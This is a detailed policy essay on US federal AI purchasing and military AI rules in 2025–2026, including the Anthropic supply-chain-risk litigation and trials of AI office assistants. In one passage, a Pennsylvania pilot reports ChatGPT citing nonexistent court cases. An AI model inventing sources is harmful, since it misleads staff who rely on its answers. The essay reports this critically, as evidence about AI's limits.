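On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means models must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means they must not favour "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

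The order applies only to what agencies buy, so a company can ignore it by giving up federal customers. But keeping a separate model for the government would be expensive for many vendors, so they may instead change the product they sell to everyone.

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies had to write the principles into contracts for language models and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They also had to give users a way to report answers that break the principles, and get documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and its limitations. OMB advised agencies against demanding a model's weights. A vendor can therefore comply largely by disclosing what it has done, which is much easier than proving that a model is neutral.

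A model's neutrality would be very hard to prove. If a user asks for unemployment figures and the model adds that the rate is higher for black workers, officials might disagree about whether the addition is relevant information or ideology. If a contract depends on that judgment, the official who makes it has a lot of power over the vendor.

### The 2026 contract clause

GSA wrote three versions of a standard contract clause to put the principles and OMB's data rules into effect. MeriTalk reported that the first draft, in March 2026, let the government suspend a tool that fell short and make the vendor pay for its removal if the tool broke the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the draft would make AI less safe by requiring systems to answer regardless of the risks.

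The March draft also banned all AI components that foreign entities made, developed or controlled, and gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". In June GSA replaced the ban with a preference for models from American companies and narrowed the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also limited vendors' removal costs and gave them a chance to correct problems before the government ended a contract.

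Companies still had major objections. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that criticised the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final version on 28 September, effective 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This wording is almost the same as the order's truth-seeking principle, so GSA kept the less contentious half of the order without naming it.

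The government can nevertheless test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract because of a vendor's failings, the vendor must pay for removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

The clause's data protections go further than those in M-25-22. They cover information about how the government uses a model, even when no single record is sensitive. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one company could reveal an investigation. The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service, and vendors must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause also covers office software in which a language model is a material feature, whereas M-25-22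 exempts common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

Vendors also have seven days to tell the agency about a material change that makes a model more biased, less accurate or less restricted by safety measures. The agency needs this notice because vendors update models often, and the results of a test in March may not apply to the version staff use in June. But the vendor decides whether a change is large enough to report, and staff could rely on the worse version for a week before anyone tells them. The benefits agency would be better protected if it also repeated its own tests after every update, and M-25-22 allows it to include this testing in the contract.

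The critics mostly reacted favourably. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Anex-Ries thought the shorter version would do much less harm but could still let an official pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

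McSherry's objection is the most serious one left. A vendor can't plan for an undefined standard that the government may apply at any time, the way it could plan for a requirement to reach 95% accuracy on a published test. Its safest response may be to make its model avoid subjects that officials dislike, even if no official asks it to.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the federal market. Prime contractors must make their "best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data through a language model, and must document those efforts. Large contractors have compliance departments for this, but smaller ones may decide that a federal contract is not worth the work, which would leave agencies with fewer suppliers.

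### After the introductory price

Cheap offers can become expensive once staff depend on the product. Dudley compares the AI deals with Microsoft's response to cyberattacks in the early 2020s, when the company pledged $150 million in technical services and offered agencies a "free" security upgrade. Agencies that took the upgrade found it hard to go back and paid higher fees. In August 2026, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* raised a similar worry that federal workers' habits might lock agencies in to the chatbots they had been using.

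The comparison is less convincing for a simple chatbot than for security software. Removing software that protects every account in a department is risky, whereas staff can learn to use a different chatbot in an afternoon. Dependence grows when an agency builds a vendor's model into its case-handling system, writes hundreds of instructions suited to that model, and lets the employees who knew the old process leave. Google's OneGov deal gives agencies another reason to stay with the company, because it builds on an earlier discount for its office software.

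The new prices also make spending hard to predict. Under the old ChatGPT deal, the benefits agency paid $1 however much it used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,500 of its 10,000 employees now each use $4 of tokens a month at list price, while the other 500 each use $400 by running AI agents. With the 50% discount, the agency pays $119,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year, and the 500 heavy users account for 84% of it. If another 500 employees start running agents, the annual bill rises to $2.6 million. Wilkinson cites warnings about this unpredictability from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester.

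GSA calls the ChatGPT pricing stable, but the discount it announced is 50% off list prices. If OpenAI raised those prices by 40%, agencies would pay 40% more. Competition from Anthropic and Google, which sell similar products to the same agencies, gives some protection, but only if agencies can switch vendors. The Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic shows that they may also need to switch for reasons other than price.

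Short extensions also make it hard for agencies to plan. Google's second extension appeared on GSA's website on 17 November 2026, two days after the previous offer had expired. An agency can't set a year's budget around a price that may change in February, and it has little time to run a proper competition if the price goes up.

Central deals may also favour large suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* reports that changes to federal purchasing rules will require agencies to buy commercial products through government-wide contracts when available. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026, a year and a half after launching the programme, according to Konkel's (2026) *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. The company, (US)AI, is unrelated to GSA's similarly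 named USAi platform.

Supporters of faster purchasing reply that slow purchasing also harms the public because it leaves agencies with outdated tools, as happened during California's eleven-year attempt to replace its unemployment system. Delay is especially harmful with AI because models improve quickly. An agency that spends 18 months choosing a model may give its staff a product that the vendor has already replaced twice.

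This is a strong argument for quick contracts, but contracts can be quick without introductory prices. An agency that pays for usage with no minimum can start just as fast and see the real cost from the first month. In that respect the 2026 deals serve the public better than the $1 offers did, even though they cost more. They are also closer to M-25-22, which warns against pricing that pushes agencies to concentrate their spending on one vendor.

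Fast purchasing does the least harm when an agency can easily switch vendors. The benefits agency could keep its instructions and documents in a form that any model can use, and test two vendors' assistants on the same 200 questions every quarter. It would then know whether a cheaper rival was good enough before its current vendor proposed a new price.

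## Military and intelligence use

The armed forces and intelligence agencies use many of the same AI models as civilian agencies, but OMB's safeguards do not cover their most sensitive systems. In 2024 Biden set separate rules for those systems. In 2026 Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, replaced those rules with policies that favour speed. Hegseth also barred Anthropic from the department's systems after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its models.

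### Separate rules and less publicity

The computer system, not the department that owns it, determines which rules apply. National security systems include those that involve intelligence work, the command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon, according to a summary of the statute by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). OMB's rules would normally cover a payroll tool at the Pentagon but not software that picks out targets.

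Some civilian safeguards make little sense for these systems. A commander can't notify people in a target area that AI helped to select it, or offer them an appeal. Publishing an inventory could also help an enemy. If the navy disclosed that its AI detected submarines by a particular sound, other navies would try to suppress that sound.

Military and intelligence uses of AI get much less outside scrutiny than civilian uses because of secrecy. FedScoop could report that Homeland Security had deleted safeguard entries from its AI inventory only because the department had published the earlier entries. Congress does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to publish such inventories. Oversight therefore falls to inspectors general, congressional committees and the agencies' own civil liberties officers, who can see classified records but can rarely discuss them in public.

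### Biden's framework of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden (2024) issued separate rules for military and intelligence use of AI in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contains most of the detail. The legal affairs site Lawfare describes the two documents as the defence and intelligence counterpart to M-24-10.

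The framework prohibited agencies from using AI for nine purposes:

- tracking or targeting people solely because they exercise their legal rights
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, religion or disability
- inferring people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring traits such as religion, race or politics from biometric data alone
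- estimating collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- making the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issuing intelligence reports that rest solely on AI without a sufficient warning to the reader
- removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The list was less restrictive than it looks, because two of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and agencies could use AI to estimate casualties once they had tested it and put trained people in charge. Biden did not ban autonomous weapons, or mass surveillance of Americans as such. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Defense Department's existing policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require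 a person to approve each attack.

To identify high-impact uses, the framework took the "principal basis" test from M-24-10 and extended it to cover risks to national security and international norms. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if, for example, AI significantly influenced whether officials classified someone as a suspected terrorist. From 22 April 2025, they had to assess such uses, test the AI in realistic conditions and train staff not to rely on it too heavily.

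A chief AI officer could waive safeguards for a particular system for up to a year and renew the waiver. The grounds for a waiver were similar to those for civilian agencies, with "exceptionally grave damage to national security" added. The officer had to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, while civilian officers had 30 days to report to OMB. Inventories also went to the adviser instead of the public. The public was to get an annual count of waivers and any oversight reports that could be released under secrecy rules.

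### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth set out a very different approach on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven fast projects to lead the effort. One would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Another, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

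Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He stated this as a general rule, without distinguishing software that drafts travel orders from software that recommends targets. The rule is plausible for travel orders, but a bad targeting recommendation can kill the wrong people. Because those deaths can't be undone, a longer delay is justified to test targeting software before it is used.

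He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, security authorisation, testing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The strategy does not limit the grounds for a waiver, set an expiry date or require a written risk assessment. As worded, the power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy and not a statute, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

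The department must also be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That would keep slow purchasing from leaving staff with outdated models. But the same deadline applies to every use, and 30 days may be enough to test a writing assistant but far too little to test how a targeting model performs with jammed sensors or decoys. Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not specifically for a measure of errors.

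Finally, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy and dependence on single vendors, and told agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies.

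Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, but officials had until 3 September to write new governance rules for national security systems. In 2025, by contrast, M-24-10 had stayed in force until OMB replaced it. Agencies' internal policies could fill some of the gap. Trump wanted the new rules to match civilian ones such as M-25-21 where appropriate, which could bring back some of the safeguards.

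Agencies must still make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. Trump also told the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, but said little about what the update should contain beyond respect for the chain of command. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

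| | Biden's framework (2024) | Hegseth's strategy (January 2026) | Trump's memorandum (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed purposes | No list; contracts must allow any lawful use | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Human judgement | Human role in nuclear decisions; oversight of high-impact uses and casualty estimates | No general rule | Commanders stay accountable; update of the autonomous weapons directive |
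| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use; independent review where practicable | Officials must remove "blockers" in testing; latest models within 30 days | Rigorous testing required; standard methods due in 120 days |
| Waivers | One or more safeguards for a particular system, up to a year, renewable | Board can waive anything not in a statute | Up to a year, for keeping contracts that the policy would otherwise end |

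The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump gave only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The criticism is fair on prohibited uses, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds hardly anything to existing law, while Biden's limits on inferring emotions or religion probably went beyond it. It is less convincing on testing, because Trump asked for common methods across agencies. He also ordered a classified annex, which may contain restrictions that outsiders cannot see.

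The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Trump issued the memorandum three months after his administration broke with Anthropic.

### The dispute with Anthropic

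Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department still gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. These undisputed facts, and most of those that follow, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

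In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two assurances. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

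Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

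Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

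Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. The company therefore sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access or change a model once the military has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

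The other designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

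On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk and treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

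Both rulings can stand. Government lawyers had argued before the appeals decision that the designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges were considering the same dispute and differed sharply on how far to trust the department's account. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the appeals ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

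Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

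For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems while civilian agencies buy it. GSA announced its discount on Claude a month after the appeals ruling.

### Who may limit military use

The government mainly argues for democratic control, since voters elect the president, who appoints the people in charge of the military, and nobody elected Amodei. Michael also gave a practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. During a missile attack, there might be no time to call. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

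Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer also argues that the department must be able to count on a critical supplier, and that it can't count on one that reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It based its limits partly on what it knew about how its models fail and partly on a moral objection to some uses, which it thought could undermine democratic values. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

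The department has a strong case for refusing such terms, because if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for which task. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier and to tell contractors not to build Claude into military systems, but it does not justify stopping those contractors from using Claude in unrelated civilian business, as Hegseth tried to do in February.

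The phrase "any lawful use" is also less definite than it seems, because in practice the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. Where Congress has not yet addressed a new kind of surveillance, the phrase allows it by default. A contractual limit is a weak remedy, because the company can drop it in the next negotiation or lose the work to a rival that never asked for one. Congress could write either limit into law, which would bind the department whichever model it bought.

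Anthropic did not ask the department to adopt AI more slowly, so the dispute is poor evidence about whether fast adoption is dangerous. According to Lawfare's summary, by the time of the California ruling the government relied mainly on its distrust of Anthropic, including a fear that the company might build undisclosed limits into its models. Testing is the best protection against hidden limits, and the department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude. The government's distrust is in tension with Hegseth's strategy, because if officials have only 30 days to deploy a model, they have less time to look for such limits and must trust the vendor more.

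### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump and Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the data company Palantir, to help choose and strike targets. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* compares the Anthropic dispute with an earlier conflict between the Pentagon and an AI developer over Maven.

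Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

It is not clear why the military hit the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

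Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His statement is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, which means the company could not check for itself whether its model had contributed.

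A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but nobody can tell from that rate whether the reviews were rushed without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when they started. Planners may have prepared many targets before the war, and several teams can work at once. If 50 teams had divided the targets equally over the 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven.

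Outdated intelligence could also have caused the strike even if no one was rushed. If reviewers relied on an old record of the site, more time with it might not have helped. Speed would be to blame if it led them to skip a search for newer images or miss a warning. Officers can also trust a wrong recommendation when they have plenty of time to consider it, so even proof that they relied too much on AI would not show that the pace was too high.

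It is also unclear whether the 2026 policies made a difference. Trump did not rescind Biden's framework until June, so its rule on casualty estimates was still formally in force when the war began. Hegseth's strategy was then only seven weeks old. It may have encouraged commanders to take more risks, but the Pentagon has not published the evidence about their decisions that would be needed to show this.

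To find out whether speed contributed to the strike, investigators would need to know when someone last checked what the building was, how much time the reviewers had, and who received any warnings. Judging AI-assisted targeting as a whole would take more data, such as the share of strikes that hit the wrong place, now and in earlier campaigns. The military may have good reasons to hide how its sensors work, but those reasons are much weaker for the basic history of a strike whose location and victims are already public.

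## What adoption has produced so far

Federal agencies reported many more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, but they have published little about whether those uses improved public services or how many people they harmed. The best evidence on whether AI helps comes from trials of AI office assistants, mostly in Britain. The two best-documented failures in benefits administration involved software that was not AI.

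### How many uses agencies report

Civilian agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a 105% increase, while Brookings and FedScoop put the rise at about 70%. The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024.

OMB adds agencies' lists to its public total as they arrive. On 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated inventory (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 376 additional uses came from the Justice Department (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The rise to 3,611 should be measured from the updated total, which gives an increase of 69%. Measuring from the first total gives 105%, because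 it counts the 376 uses that agencies reported late for 2024 as growth in 2025.

Even 69% probably overstates the growth, because NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425 came mainly from counting research. Officials told GAO that NASA's list had shrunk in 2024 after new guidance clarified which research projects counted. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much in 2025. The Energy Department's list also shrank in 2024 because of the new guidance, then grew from 79 uses to 340. The government-wide increase is 51% excluding NASA and about 40% excluding both agencies, although some of the Energy Department's growth may be real.

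The inventory includes systems that agencies are not using. About 9% of the 2025 entries, or roughly 325, describe uses that agencies had already retired. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still in a pilot or had not been deployed. Entries also vary in what they cover. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, sometimes more than once. Two Justice Department offices each listed what seems to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

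Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) reported 76% of all AI uses in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. Without NASA, which is a large agency, the share would have risen only to about 73%. The average large agency reported 211 uses, compared with 48 at a midsize agency and five at a small one. Part of the gap reflects what agencies do, since a department that runs hospitals has more images to analyse than a small commission. Small agencies may also lack the staff and money to experiment.

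The inventories are least informative about ordinary chatbots. For 2025, OMB had agencies report commercial off-the-shelf products in a consolidated list because it considered listing every use separately impractical. A chatbot that 50,000 people use for dozens of purposes may therefore add nothing to the count of 3,611.

Eric Ueland of OMB said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, about two dozen of the most important, had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Several agencies covered by the Act, including the National Science Foundation, employ far fewer than 10,000 people, so either nearly every agency large enough to qualify had done this, or the count includes contractors.

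Many employees who have access to a chatbot don't use it. When GSA launched an internal chatbot, 35% of its staff tried it at least once in the first five weeks, according to GSA's own evaluation. Other workers use AI that their employer never provided. In March 2025, 68% of 3,362 public sector workers surveyed in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union had used generative AI at work, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). That figure includes people who used it only once, so it doesn't measure how often workers use AI.

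Reported uses of generative AI have grown especially fast. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, they rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110. More than half of the 282 were still being planned, purchased or developed. About 61% supported internal work such as writing and searching documents, and 15% supported services to the public.

### Time that staff say they saved

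Savings in staff time, higher output and better public services each need their own evidence, because one does not guarantee the next. Forecasts are a poor substitute for that evidence. Dedyaev cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could free between 96.7 million and 1.2 billion federal working hours a year, a roughly twelvefold range.

Four government trials asked staff how much time an AI assistant saved them. Three took place in British departments and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The reports on these trials are the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's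 *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) describes the fourth, a year-long trial by the state government.

| Trial | Participants | Measure | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff, of whom 7,115 answered the survey | Staff chose a range for their daily saving | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 staff with Copilot, of whom 1,716 answered; 2,535 answers from staff without it | Comparison of the two groups' answers | 19 minutes a day |
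| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences; 300 usable diaries | Staff logged each task and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot | From 1.3 hours per document drafted to a loss of 0.6 hours per scheduling task |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | 175 employees, of whom 136 gave feedback | Staff estimated their saving in an exit survey | 95 minutes a day |

The Government Digital Service asked participants to choose from ranges of daily time savings, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. It averaged the midpoints of their answers, counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. The result was 26 minutes a day, which it calculated would add up to 13 days a year. But almost two thirds of the participants did not answer. If they had all saved nothing, the average would be nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, since about 80% of licence holders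 used Copilot at least once a month. However, people who like a tool are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

The Department for Work and Pensions trial had the strongest design of the four because it also surveyed staff without Copilot and adjusted the comparison for differences in job, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI. Still, the participants had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody had recorded how long their tasks took before the trial. No front-line staff from the Jobcentres, which deal with benefit claimants, took part. The department's estimated savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails are both more than the 19-minute average across eight tasks, so that average is hard to read as a daily total.

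Evaluators at the Department for Business and Trade corrected the time savings that staff estimated in their diaries. They counted time spent as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The correction is harsh on new tasks, some of which may have been worth doing, but without it staff would have counted time "saved" on work they would not otherwise have done. Licence holders also averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so even a large saving per task might not add up to much over a week.

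Both departments took part in the cross-government trial, so the three British results do not independently confirm one another.

Pennsylvania's figure of 95 minutes saved per day is the least reliable. The participants were volunteers, and the state warned that they did not represent its workforce. They reported using ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day, so each minute with it would have replaced almost four minutes of ordinary work. That is plausible for a first draft of a letter but not for work that needs careful checking. One participant who asked about case law found that ChatGPT cited cases that did not exist and that its legal answers were "almost never correct". On average, participants had expected to use it for six kinds of task but reported using it for about half as many.

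A saving of 95 minutes is about a fifth of a working day. An office that gained that much should have shorter queues or more finished work, which its managers could measure without relying on anyone's estimate of time saved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still reported the participants' estimate in August 2026, six months after Massachusetts announced that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 executive-branch staff.

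Time saved may be the wrong measure of Copilot's value to some staff. Neurodiverse employees at the Department for Business and Trade were more satisfied with it than their colleagues. An employee with a hearing disability said that automatic meeting notes let them take a sip of water without worrying about missing something. In the cross-government survey, 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot. These are benefits to employees, even if they do not shorten anyone's wait for a decision.

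### Measured work and better services

Results depended heavily on the task when evaluators timed and marked people's work. The Department for Business and Trade observed six staff with Copilot and five without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the work out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
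| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

With only eleven people, one unusually skilled or slow participant could change any of these figures. The Excel result is still a reason for caution about self-reported savings. Staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, and the saving was still about 36 minutes per task after the evaluators' corrections.

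*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment with a similar pattern. When participants answered questions about documents, human markers scored generative AI users 17% higher than a control group, and the AI users took 34% less time. On a data task, the AI users scored 12% lower and were no faster. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and AI has become much better at data analysis since, so an agency should run its own test before assuming that the weakness remains.

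People may continue to misjudge how much AI helps them even as the models improve. In a randomised trial published in the United States in March 2026, researchers used real past cases to test an AI system meant to help examiners establish the facts of a case. The examiners rated the system highly, and its fact-finding was much better than that in the historical records, but it improved neither the quality nor the speed of their work. If the researchers had only compared the system with the old records, they would have thought it a success.

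None of these trials measured whether the public benefited, for example through faster decisions for claimants. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues of Copilot users had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the extra time on strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

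Pennsylvania came closest to a visible result. Contractors had to follow 93 state IT policies that filled more than 500 pages, and state staff used ChatGPT to help reduce them to 34 policies. Shorter rules should save companies time, regardless of how much time the staff saved. The state could have simplified its policies without AI, though, and the pilot doesn't show how much longer that would have taken.

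Federal agencies have published less evidence of this kind. In September 2026, GSA (2026) listed an evaluation of its USAi trial as complete but had not posted the results. GSA described the evaluation as formative, which usually means it aims to improve a programme rather than measure its effects.

### Documented failures

Evidence of harm is even less complete, because the inventories list AI systems but not their mistakes. Outsiders often can't tell what part AI played, as with the Minab school strike. Most documented cases became public through lawsuits, official inquiries or leaks.

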